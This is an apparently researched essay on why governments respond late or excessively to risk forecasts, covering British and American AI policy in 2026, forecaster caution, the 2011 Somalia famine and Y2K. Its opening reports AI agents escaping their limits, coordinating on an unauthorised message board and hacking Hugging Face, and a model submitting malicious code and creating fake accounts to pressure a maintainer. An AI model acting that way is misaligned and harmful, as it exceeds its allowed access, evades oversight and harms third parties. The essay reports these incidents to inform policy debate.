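In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Kokotajlo (2026) put their number at about a thousand in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of good behaviour.

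Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for such behaviour, reported incidents that summer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how, in one of its July tests, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

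These incidents were evidence about how AI agents behave, and only indirectly about when AI will be able to do research unaided. But they made an abstract worry much easier to explain to politicians. Kokotajlo told senators that automated research could involve groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### Britain's response

British politicians first pointed to recent AI incidents. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, science committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government was responding to rapidly advancing capabilities and "a series of recent incidents". He also cited tests,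 published by the AI Security Institute in May, showing that the length of the hacking and other cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

The government was still undecided about new laws. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told another committee only that ministers were keeping all potential interventions "under consideration". A few days later, he said in response to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that the risks had grown and countries must build their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

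On 12 October the government announced the measures described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Departments would make more use of AI to find weaknesses in their own computer systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000. Officials would prepare for a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also promised to "explore" stronger legal protections and to look at how companies could report near misses. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

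Members of Parliament wanted the government to do more. The next day the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) cites whistleblowers, resignations and warnings of extreme risk as reasons for the inquiry. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British policy. The government had no statutory power to examine AI models or stop a dangerous one, and companies had no general duty to report incidents. The committee also wanted controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release.

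On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day and told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

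Much of what Burnham described was not new.

| | New on the day | Already under way or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Wider use of AI in government cyber defence; planning for incidents involving AI agents | Tests of the latest models; possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| 30 November | Cabinet committee; proposed compact; review of departments' cyber defences; amendment promising a review of whether the bill should cover government services | £500 million from the Budget and £200 million from the last Spending Review; the bill itself; AI as a G20 priority |

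The £500 million is substantial, but it also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The bill would make essential services report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. It would be useful against AI-assisted hacking, but it was designed for cyber security. The measures Burnham announced would not give the institute a right to examine a new model. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

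The G20 plan was also older than the letter. *Artificial Intelligence* (Collins and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary question and its answer, records that Burnham had already promised at the UN General Assembly to put AI at the heart of the presidency. On 30 November he added a name and four principles: people can control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. None of the four requires anyone to slow down, whereas Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

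The G20 is a reasonable place to try, because it includes the United States, China and the EU. China already accepted broad principles at Bletchley. The EU has gone further, with binding rules for general-purpose models, but has postponed other obligations to December 2027. The AI Futures Project expects that AI will probably have overtaken the best human researchers by then.

### Voluntary promises in the United States

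The American government relied on commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as the administration's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the industry was accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws.

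Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The administration uses the new term for all AI, so the change doesn't by itself show that it accepted the shortest forecasts.

The next day, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked for far more openness, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had been given six days on site. He also proposed cutting the share of computing power that the leading companies use for AI research from roughly half to, for example, 10%.

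In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the federal AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent part of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The arrangement could get urgent findings to the president faster, but it raised concerns about independence because it could also let political staff influence what the testers examine or tell anyone else.

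The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make the voluntary promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

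Congress may go further after the Democrats take control of both houses in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. A new law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, but a committee can issue a subpoena without either. Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence missing from METR's public report.

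### Did forecasts or incidents move governments?

The Hugging Face attack happened before all of these measures. METR's report and the forecasts that followed it came too late to explain Britain's September statement, the American accord or the October package. Officials at the time also cited the incidents as a reason, and Onwurah asked about the attack directly. This fits governments' wider tendency to respond more to events than to warnings.

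The dates alone make incidents look like a stronger explanation for government action than they are. Forecasts had already shortened in April, and the AI Security Institute had published its evidence of fast progress in May. Warnings from inside the industry were also becoming more prominent. In his October speech, Narayan said that the public had recently heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took them seriously. Officials may also have seen private evidence, since the institute tests new models, and they could have learned what was in a forecast before it was published.

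Burnham's announcement is the best evidence that forecasts mattered. It came 25 days after METR's report, and his main warning was about AI that builds its own successors, which was also the subject of the November revisions. The July attack alone would not have shown that such AI was close. But Burnham had other reasons to act that week. Someone had recently attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, probably with the help of AI, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the announcement. The forecasts therefore seem to have changed what he warned about more than what the government spent or required.

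Such an effect is less evident in Washington. The December deadlines implemented an accord that the companies had signed five weeks before METR's report, so the report at most sped up the administration's work.

Whether governments are responding to an incident or a forecast also affects which measures they choose. After an agent attacks someone, it makes sense to strengthen cyber defences, require incident reports and hire auditors. These measures would also help with automated research, but they do not address the main danger Kokotajlo described, that a company could hand its research over to AI before it releases anything to the public. Controls on internal use, which the Commons committee recommended, and limits on computing power for research would address this danger much more directly. Neither Burnham nor the White House announced either measure.

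Four weeks after the November forecasts, it is too early to call the response an underreaction. Congress took four months to fund extra defence spending after Sputnik, and the White House took 13 months to bring forward its quantum deadlines after the estimate fell. But the AI Futures Project's forecast leaves little time. Even if Britain secures its compact before its presidency ends, companies may have automated their research by the time governments put it into operation. A government can demand a company's internal data much sooner, and the data would be useful to officials whether they expect AGI in 2027 or 2050.

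## Why do institutions respond late?

Responding to a forecast depends on several groups of people, and any of them can cause a delay. Forecasters may be slow to revise it, and officials may not believe the revision. Politicians may believe it but gain nothing by acting. Even a determined minister has to get money or a law through institutions that rarely change policy.

### Cautious forecasters

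Governments can respond late simply because their forecasters were late. Nordhaus found that economic and energy forecasters revised their forecasts too slowly when news arrived, and climate scientists may have a similar habit. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed comparisons between IPCC projections and what later happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature projections were more accurate, and the IPCC's first report had projected too much warming, but overall the later reports' projections were more often too low than too high.

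Brysse and colleagues think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, partly because false alarms damage their reputations. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones opened in 2011.

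Committees may be more cautious than their members. The scientists who wrote the IPCC's 2007 report knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than the models showed. They had no reliable way to project this, so their range for sea level rise by 2100, 18–59 cm, excluded any further acceleration of the ice. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. The report explained the omission, but a planner who copied only the range would have missed it. Several IPCC authors still defend the decision as the best possible at the time. The wider evidence of such caution comes from only a handful of overlapping studies.

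AI forecasters have recently made larger errors in the same direction. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who scored AI forecasts that October, had also underestimated progress, despite being more optimistic than most. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

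Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, even though the fast trend continued. Forecasters' accuracy also varied by question. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment by now, so a labour ministry that relied on them would not have been surprised.

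### Warnings that officials doubt

Historians of surprise attacks have long studied timely warnings that had no effect. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor found that American intelligence had many signs of a Japanese attack, mixed with a much larger number of irrelevant or misleading ones. The important signs were easy to pick out only afterwards. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that the leaders who use intelligence cause more failures than the people who collect it. He also thought some failures were inevitable, because a system that misses fewer attacks will raise more false alarms.

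Erik Dahl's 2013 book compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that governments stopped, and finds that broad warnings seldom helped. Governments acted when they had precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders already inclined to listen. This is discouraging for forecasts of AGI or a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which are broad warnings almost by definition, and precise evidence may arrive too late to use.

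Even precise evidence can fail to persuade officials if it contradicts what they already believe. This happened in 1947, when calcium shipments pointed to a large Soviet reactor programme.

Christoph Meyer and colleagues, who study warnings of war, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of who gives it or how they present it. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) supports the point about who gives it with an experiment in which policymakers chose between programmes for raising school enrolment. They would accept a programme whose estimated effect was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, a difference larger than the total effect of most such programmes.

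### Experiments on officials

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how people in government and development agencies respond to evidence. Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people, mostly through World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results and gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than each person had expected.

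The researchers calculated k, the weight each person put on the new evidence, from the answers. It was about 0.17 higher when the news was good. When they kept only answers with a k between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to between 0.05 and 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Participants also seemed to give too little weight to how precise the evidence was. After six studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a perfect reasoner, and would be too confident in that estimate. The researchers who took part as participants were not detectably less biased than the policymakers.

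Officials who discount bad news will be slow to accept a warning, though learning that a programme works less well than hoped is different from learning of a danger. A larger experiment in Brazil also found no bias against bad news. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then showed them the results of real studies. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, but around a quarter did not move at all.

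The Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly enough. One study had 11 times as many participants as another, so it should have received 11 times as much weight relative to the officials' own views, but it received only 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues cannot tell whether the officials trusted the large study too little or the small one too much. If they trusted the large one too little, governments will tend to respond most slowly, relative to how they should, when the evidence is best.

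A second experiment measured whether mayors acted on research. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and left another 937 uninvited. About 38% of those invited came. When the team telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality used them by about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly zero to 21 points.

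That is an impressive result for a 45-minute talk. But the estimate also implies that more than half of the municipalities whose mayors attended were still not using reminder letters up to two years later, even though the letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, and bring in money. Better information would probably speed up some responses to forecasts, but it would leave most of the delay in place, especially for expensive measures.

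### Few votes for prevention

Leaders who believe a warning may still see no advantage in acting on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 US counties. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

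By one estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The figure is uncertain because counties often receive this money after a terrible year, when damage would probably have fallen anyway. Controlling for earlier damage and relief spending reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth. Even if the true benefit were only $3, the government would be neglecting a very good investment.

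Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters care about disaster relief but not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their national surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief and said they would reward candidates who provided it. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other measures.

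Both findings can be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief arrives when a disaster is already in the news, but a flood prevented by a levee gets no coverage, so politicians get little credit for preparing early. A ballot measure removes this problem because voters see the proposed spending directly. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. In that case, publicity might speed up preparation more than trying to change voters' values would.

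### Friction

Political scientists have a more general explanation for delay, which also accounts for the sudden changes that follow. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) observe that governments have plenty of information but too little attention. Officials follow a few indicators and neglect the others until something forces them to look. For example, American policymakers had ample information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared in the press.

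Changing a law or a budget takes effort, and opponents can block it, so weak signals produce no change. The gap between current policy and the right policy grows until it is large enough to overcome this resistance. Suppose the right budget for a programme rises by $10 million a year, but its supporters cannot win an increase until it is $50 million too small. The budget stays flat for five years and then jumps by $50 million.

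Jones and Baumgartner tested the idea on US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003. The simplest rival theory is that each year's policy is last year's plus a small adjustment:

policy this year = policy last year + adjustment

The actual budget changes included far more tiny changes and far more enormous ones than a bell curve would predict. Other researchers have found the same pattern in British and German national budgets and in Danish local ones. If officials based each adjustment on many different indicators, the adjustments should follow a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences usually does.

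*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This would help explain why speeches and reviews tend to follow a forecast revision sooner than money or binding rules do.

The budget pattern is weaker evidence of *excessive* delay. A rational government following the start-or-wait rule could also do nothing for years and then launch a large programme. Some of the jumps may also reflect sudden changes in the world. Combining many indicators smooths out most shocks, but a war can outweigh all the others. Workman and Thomas (2024) add that researchers still dispute whether the usual statistic for these budget changes measures what the theory is about. The friction model explains well why policy moves in jumps, but we need to look at individual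 cases to judge whether a jump came too late.

### Risks beyond the planning horizon

Planning rules can cause delay even when nobody doubts the forecast. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) reports that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

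If an assessment covers only the next two years, an emerging risk enters it too late for any measure that takes longer than that to work. A five-year programme started at that point would take effect three years after the risk arrived. Kokotajlo's forecast for automated AI researchers came within the two-year horizon only when he moved it from the end of 2028, his date at the start of August 2026, to 2027, his date that November. The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, would stay outside the horizon for more than two decades.

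The limit exists because officials cannot rank risks by likelihood without estimating the likelihood, and estimates for new and distant dangers are often little better than guesses. A short horizon is sensible for a team planning for next winter's emergencies, provided somebody else is responsible for slower ones. The British government has other processes, including scenarios for AI in 2030 and an assessment of how well it could respond to emergencies in general. But Mengesha and colleagues argue that the scenarios describe possible futures without specifying what the government would need to be able to do in them.

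### Somalia, 2011

The 2011 famine in Somalia is a useful test of these explanations because the forecasts were good and the response was still late. In August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government funds, warned that a cooling of the Pacific known as La Niña was likely to bring poor rains to East Africa that autumn. Those rains failed. By March 2011, analysts warned that a second failure could cause famine, and the spring rains failed too. The United Nations declared a famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July, and donors greatly increased their funding only around that time. About 258,000 people died, roughly half of them children under five.

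Slow forecasting cannot explain the late response, and neither can ignorance, because the analysts repeatedly briefed donors and aid agencies. Access to the victims was a more serious problem. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned several aid agencies, and organisations feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if their supplies reached the group. But the US government eased its rules within weeks of the declaration, and it could presumably have done so in the spring. In *A Dangerous Delay* (2012), Oxfam and Save the Children found that the response was also late in Kenya and Ethiopia, which al-Shabaab did not control.

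Political incentives and friction fit the timing better. In March, a minister in a donor country could show voters only rainfall maps, but by July there was television footage of starving children. The declaration also gave agencies a reason to override their normal budgets and rules. The UN's criteria for declaring a famine include a death rate of at least two people per 10,000 every day, so donors who waited for the declaration were waiting for proof that many people were already dying.

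### Delay as a filter

Officials can argue that they have to ignore most warnings because few are followed by disasters. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 possible threats, of which 10 are real, and warn about 90% of the real threats and 10% of the others. They will issue 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so each warning has about an 8% chance of being right. An official who spends heavily on every warning will waste most of the money.

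Early alarms can prove unfounded, which is a good argument for waiting before taking expensive measures. When NASA warned of an Arctic ozone hole in 1992, and when the Atlantic circulation weakened in 2009–10, more data soon showed that the immediate alarm was unfounded. But an 8% chance of damage justifies any measure that costs less than 8% of the damage it would prevent. That is why the American network that detected the first Soviet atomic test could tolerate so many false alarms.

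A sensible filter should also let stronger evidence through. In the example, a second warning based on independent evidence would raise the chance of a real threat from 8% to 45%. Officials who give a study 1.8 times the weight when it deserves 11 times filter poorly and may dismiss the second warning almost as easily as the first.

Donors had some reason to wait in the autumn of 2010, when good spring rains might still have prevented a famine in Somalia. By March they had seen one rainy season fail and had a specific warning about the next. They could have sent any surplus food to another country that needed it, so a false alarm would have wasted little. If food took four months to arrive, an order placed in March would have reached Somalia in July, while one placed after the famine declaration would have arrived in late November.

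## Why do institutions overreact, and why do the measures outlast the forecast?

Governments that ignore most warnings sometimes spend far too much on the few they accept. Officials may overestimate the danger, or they may judge it correctly and still have reasons to do more than it calls for. Once a measure has a budget and staff, it can survive long after experts have withdrawn the forecast that prompted it.

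### Four kinds of overreaction

In 2012 Moshe Maor classified overreactions by whether the event behind them was good or bad, and by whether officials overestimated its importance or judged it accurately. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | Officials overestimate it | Officials judge it accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Bad event | Buying missiles to match a rival force that doesn't exist | Imposing costly permanent checks after an accident that everyone knows was a freak |
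| Good event | Subsidising a breakthrough that turns out to be minor | Spending a real windfall on projects nobody needs |

Better forecasting can prevent only the overreactions in the middle column. Officials in the right-hand column already have accurate information, so their overreactions must come from their incentives, their emotions or the way they make decisions.

### Overreacting on purpose

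Maor later argued that leaders sometimes overreact deliberately, mostly when they are vulnerable to voters and want to follow public opinion or claim credit for taking an extreme position. Leaders may also underreact deliberately to avoid blame, then overreact to make up for it. That could explain why some governments go from doing nothing to doing too much.

Deliberate overreaction can work. Maor's *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* gives the example of central banks that, during the 2007–08 financial crisis, followed Walter Bagehot's 1873 advice to lend freely in a panic, at a high interest rate and against good collateral. Nobody can value collateral reliably during a panic, so a central bank that follows this advice has to accept more risk than it normally would. Mario Draghi's promise to do "whatever it takes" for the euro was similarly open-ended. It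 calmed investors so well that the European Central Bank never used the bond-buying programme it created to back the promise.

Such promises can work with little action because they change what people expect. If investors believe that a central bank will buy unlimited amounts of a bond, they stop selling it and the bank may not have to buy any. A show of resolve might deter a hostile government in the same way.

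But a promise that saves a currency at little cost has benefits that far exceed its costs, so it is hard to see why it counts as an overreaction. It looks excessive only if one compares its size with that of the problem and ignores its effect on expectations. Other deliberate overreactions benefit the leader but leave the public worse off, and these really are overreactions even if they achieve what the leader wanted.

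It is also hard to prove that a leader overreacted deliberately. Maor wants evidence that officials thought the measure disproportionate, designed it in a way likely to make it so, and debated the choice carefully. This usually requires first-hand accounts. The story that Robert McNamara privately agreed 450 missiles would be as effective as 950 is the kind of evidence Maor wants, but it comes from a journalist.

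### In proportion to the politics

In *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, Daugbjerg and McConnell object that Maor pays too little attention to politics. Leaders respond to political threats as well as to the problem a policy is meant to solve, so much of what looks disproportionate to the problem may be a proportionate response to those threats. McNamara's 950 missiles, for example, were more than deterrence required, but he said they were the fewest he could take to Congress.

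This explains well why leaders overreact, but it is a poor standard for judging them. If a minister's survival in office counts as a benefit, almost any popular measure becomes proportionate, however much public money it wastes. It seems better to define overreaction by the costs and benefits to the public and treat politics as one of its causes.

Daugbjerg and McConnell's objection affects which alternatives are worth considering, because a smaller programme does no good if the legislature rejects it. If Congress would otherwise have bought the several thousand missiles the air force wanted, McNamara may have chosen the least wasteful option available. Anyone who calls his decision an overreaction has to show that he could have got a smaller number through Congress.

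### Fear, blame and rivals

People tend to overestimate the probability of a danger they can easily imagine. A worst case is much easier to imagine than a probability, and the public often hears the worst case without being told how likely it is. Many people, for example, took Britain's worst-case figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths for a prediction.

Fear can also spread between governments. Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, studied how three countries responded to Covid-19. They describe how negative emotions build up, fear spreads, governments copy one another, and the crisis becomes intractable. Copying can be rational, since a government that locks down may know something others don't. But if ten governments lock down because another did, their agreement adds little evidence to the first decision. Many people dispute Hafsi and Baba's view that the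 lockdowns were overreactions. Heather Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry, for example, concluded that Britain had done too little, too late.

Officials may also expect more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage. It is worth buying if the chance of the damage is above 10%. But an official who expects five times as much blame for a dollar of damage as for a dollar of waste will buy it whenever the chance is above 2%. When the chance is between 2% and 10%, buying the measure reduces the blame the official can expect, but on average it costs the public more than it saves.

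This seems to contradict the evidence that politicians neglect prevention because it wins few votes. How well known the warning is probably explains the difference. Voters won't blame a minister for ignoring a report they never heard of, but a minister who ignores a famous warning could lose their job if it comes true. The same minister may therefore do too little about obscure dangers and too much about famous ones. Reviews that look only for underreaction strengthen the incentive to overreact. Bavli and colleagues found that even the Lancet's Covid commission, which mentioned some harms of the restrictions, left them out of its recommendations.

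Rivalry adds another reason to overreact. If two governments read a forecast that a new weapon is possible, each may build it for fear that the other will. Each can then cite the other's programme as proof that the forecast was right. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the United States and the Soviet Union had each expanded their missile forces partly in response to the other. A similar fear could lead governments to race towards AGI, but it doesn't apply to forecasts about a virus or an ocean current.

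Some people also make money from a threat. In the late 1990s, organisations around the world paid to repair computer programs that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The market research firm IDC estimated that they had overspent by about $70 billion, according to Computerworld. IDC's John Gantz called part of the excess a "hype tax" and attributed the hype to politicians, the media and consultants. Consultants who sell repairs have a reason to exaggerate the danger. But they would also profit from a real one, so it makes more sense to get a second opinion than to dismiss their warning.

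### Why measures stay

A measure gains defenders as soon as it starts. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and employs 1,000 people in a country with 50 million taxpayers. Cancelling it would save each taxpayer $2 a year, which few would notice, but the employees would lose their jobs, so they might campaign hard to keep the programme. Contracts can also bind the government, as Britain found when it tried to reduce its swine flu vaccine order.

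Leaving a measure in place also takes less effort than removing it. The need to find time and votes slows a law's repeal just as it slowed its passage. Officials usually don't have to explain why they kept a measure, but they will be blamed if they cancel it and the danger returns. Agencies can also survive by changing their purpose, as Britain's AI institute did when it replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

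The best-known account of the ratchet is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and never shrank all the way back. But persistence alone doesn't prove that a measure should have ended, because a measure is often much cheaper to keep running than to set up.

Suppose the measure in the earlier example, which costs $1 billion and would avoid a $10 billion loss, also costs $50 million a year to run. Delaying construction by a year then saves $200 million instead of $150 million, so the government should start building only if the chance of the loss in the year left unprotected is above 2%. Once it has spent the $1 billion, another year's protection costs only $50 million, so it should keep running the measure as long as the annual chance is above 0.5%. If one forecast raises the chance to 3%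 and a later one lowers it to 1%, the government is right to build the measure after the first and to keep running it after the second.

This argument would not have justified the full Minuteman programme. When the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply in September 1961, the United States had not yet built most of the 1,000 Minutemen, so it could still have saved much of their cost. A ratchet is easiest to identify when, as here, a government keeps paying to expand a measure after the reason for it has gone.

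Some measures do end promptly. Bob Bennett, chairman of the US Senate's special committee on the year 2000 problem, disbanded it within weeks of the new year, Deseret News reported. This was unusually easy because the danger had a date, after which hardly anyone could argue that the committee was still necessary. Forecasts of AGI or of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation have no such date, so supporters of a measure can always say that the danger is still coming. Measures also end when they have powerful opponents, as Biden's AI order did.

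### What false alarms cost

Overreaction could do further harm if people stop listening to warnings. Most of the good evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms. They allowed for other factors, such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. When the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by issuing warnings more readily, because the harm from extra false alarms would offset the benefit of detecting more tornadoes.

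But casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. People were less likely to take protective action in counties with a higher share of false alarms, but they did not think false alarms were more common there. False alarms should not discourage people who haven't noticed them, so something else about these counties may explain part of the result. The paper also cites older studies of hurricanes and floods that found no such effect.

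Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took protective action. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice the false ones. The survey relied on what people remembered doing, so it is weaker evidence than a count of deaths, but it measures behaviour more directly.

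Together, these studies suggest that false alarms may do moderate harm, but they do not show that people stop listening altogether. Forecasters should therefore avoid careless warnings, but the chance of being wrong gives them little reason to keep quiet about a serious danger.

The results may not apply to ministers, who receive fewer warnings and may remember each one better, or to measures that require more than sheltering in a basement for a few minutes. Bavli and colleagues argue that ignoring the harms of Covid restrictions damaged trust in health authorities. They point to rising exemptions from childhood vaccination in the United States and parts of Canada, but say the connection needs more research.

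### The year 2000 problem

A successful precaution can look like an overreaction because the disaster never happens. This makes the response to the year 2000 computer problem hard to judge. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* puts worldwide spending at about $500 billion, and Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported an estimated £20 billion for the UK alone. On 1 January 2000 there were only scattered failures.

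That result is almost no help in judging whether Britain needed to spend the money, because little would have gone wrong whether the repairs averted a real danger or there had never been much danger. Countries that did less provide better evidence, because they should have had serious problems if the danger was as great as experts feared.

Italy's government began its national Y2K programme only in January 1999, and a cabinet official apologised for starting "a little late", according to Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. Only six countries in sub-Saharan Africa had a national programme at that time. Russia's defence ministry skipped the line-by-line check of its programs because it lacked time, according to an American military message quoted by Nextgov (1999). In September 1999, a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia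 and Italy (Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). All three countries entered 2000 with few reported problems.

In *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), the economist John Quiggin contrasts Australia, which spent $12 billion preparing for Y2K, with countries that did almost nothing and were unaffected. He regards this contrast as clear evidence that experts had overstated the risk.

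People who defend the spending reply that the comparison is unfair. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that developing countries and Russia depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. That doesn't explain Italy, but Italian companies may have prepared even though the government's programme started late. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* acknowledged that accurate information about other countries' preparations had been hard to get. Late starters could probably also buy software that others had already repaired. Bennett added that some countries had hidden their problems out of embarrassment, though many serious failures would have been difficult to hide.

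These replies weaken Quiggin's comparison, but some also suggest that many organisations could have waited. Young observes in *Reflection on Y2K* that even companies that started late usually met the deadline. But not everyone could have waited for someone else to repair the software, and a bank or power company had much more to lose from a failure than a small shop.

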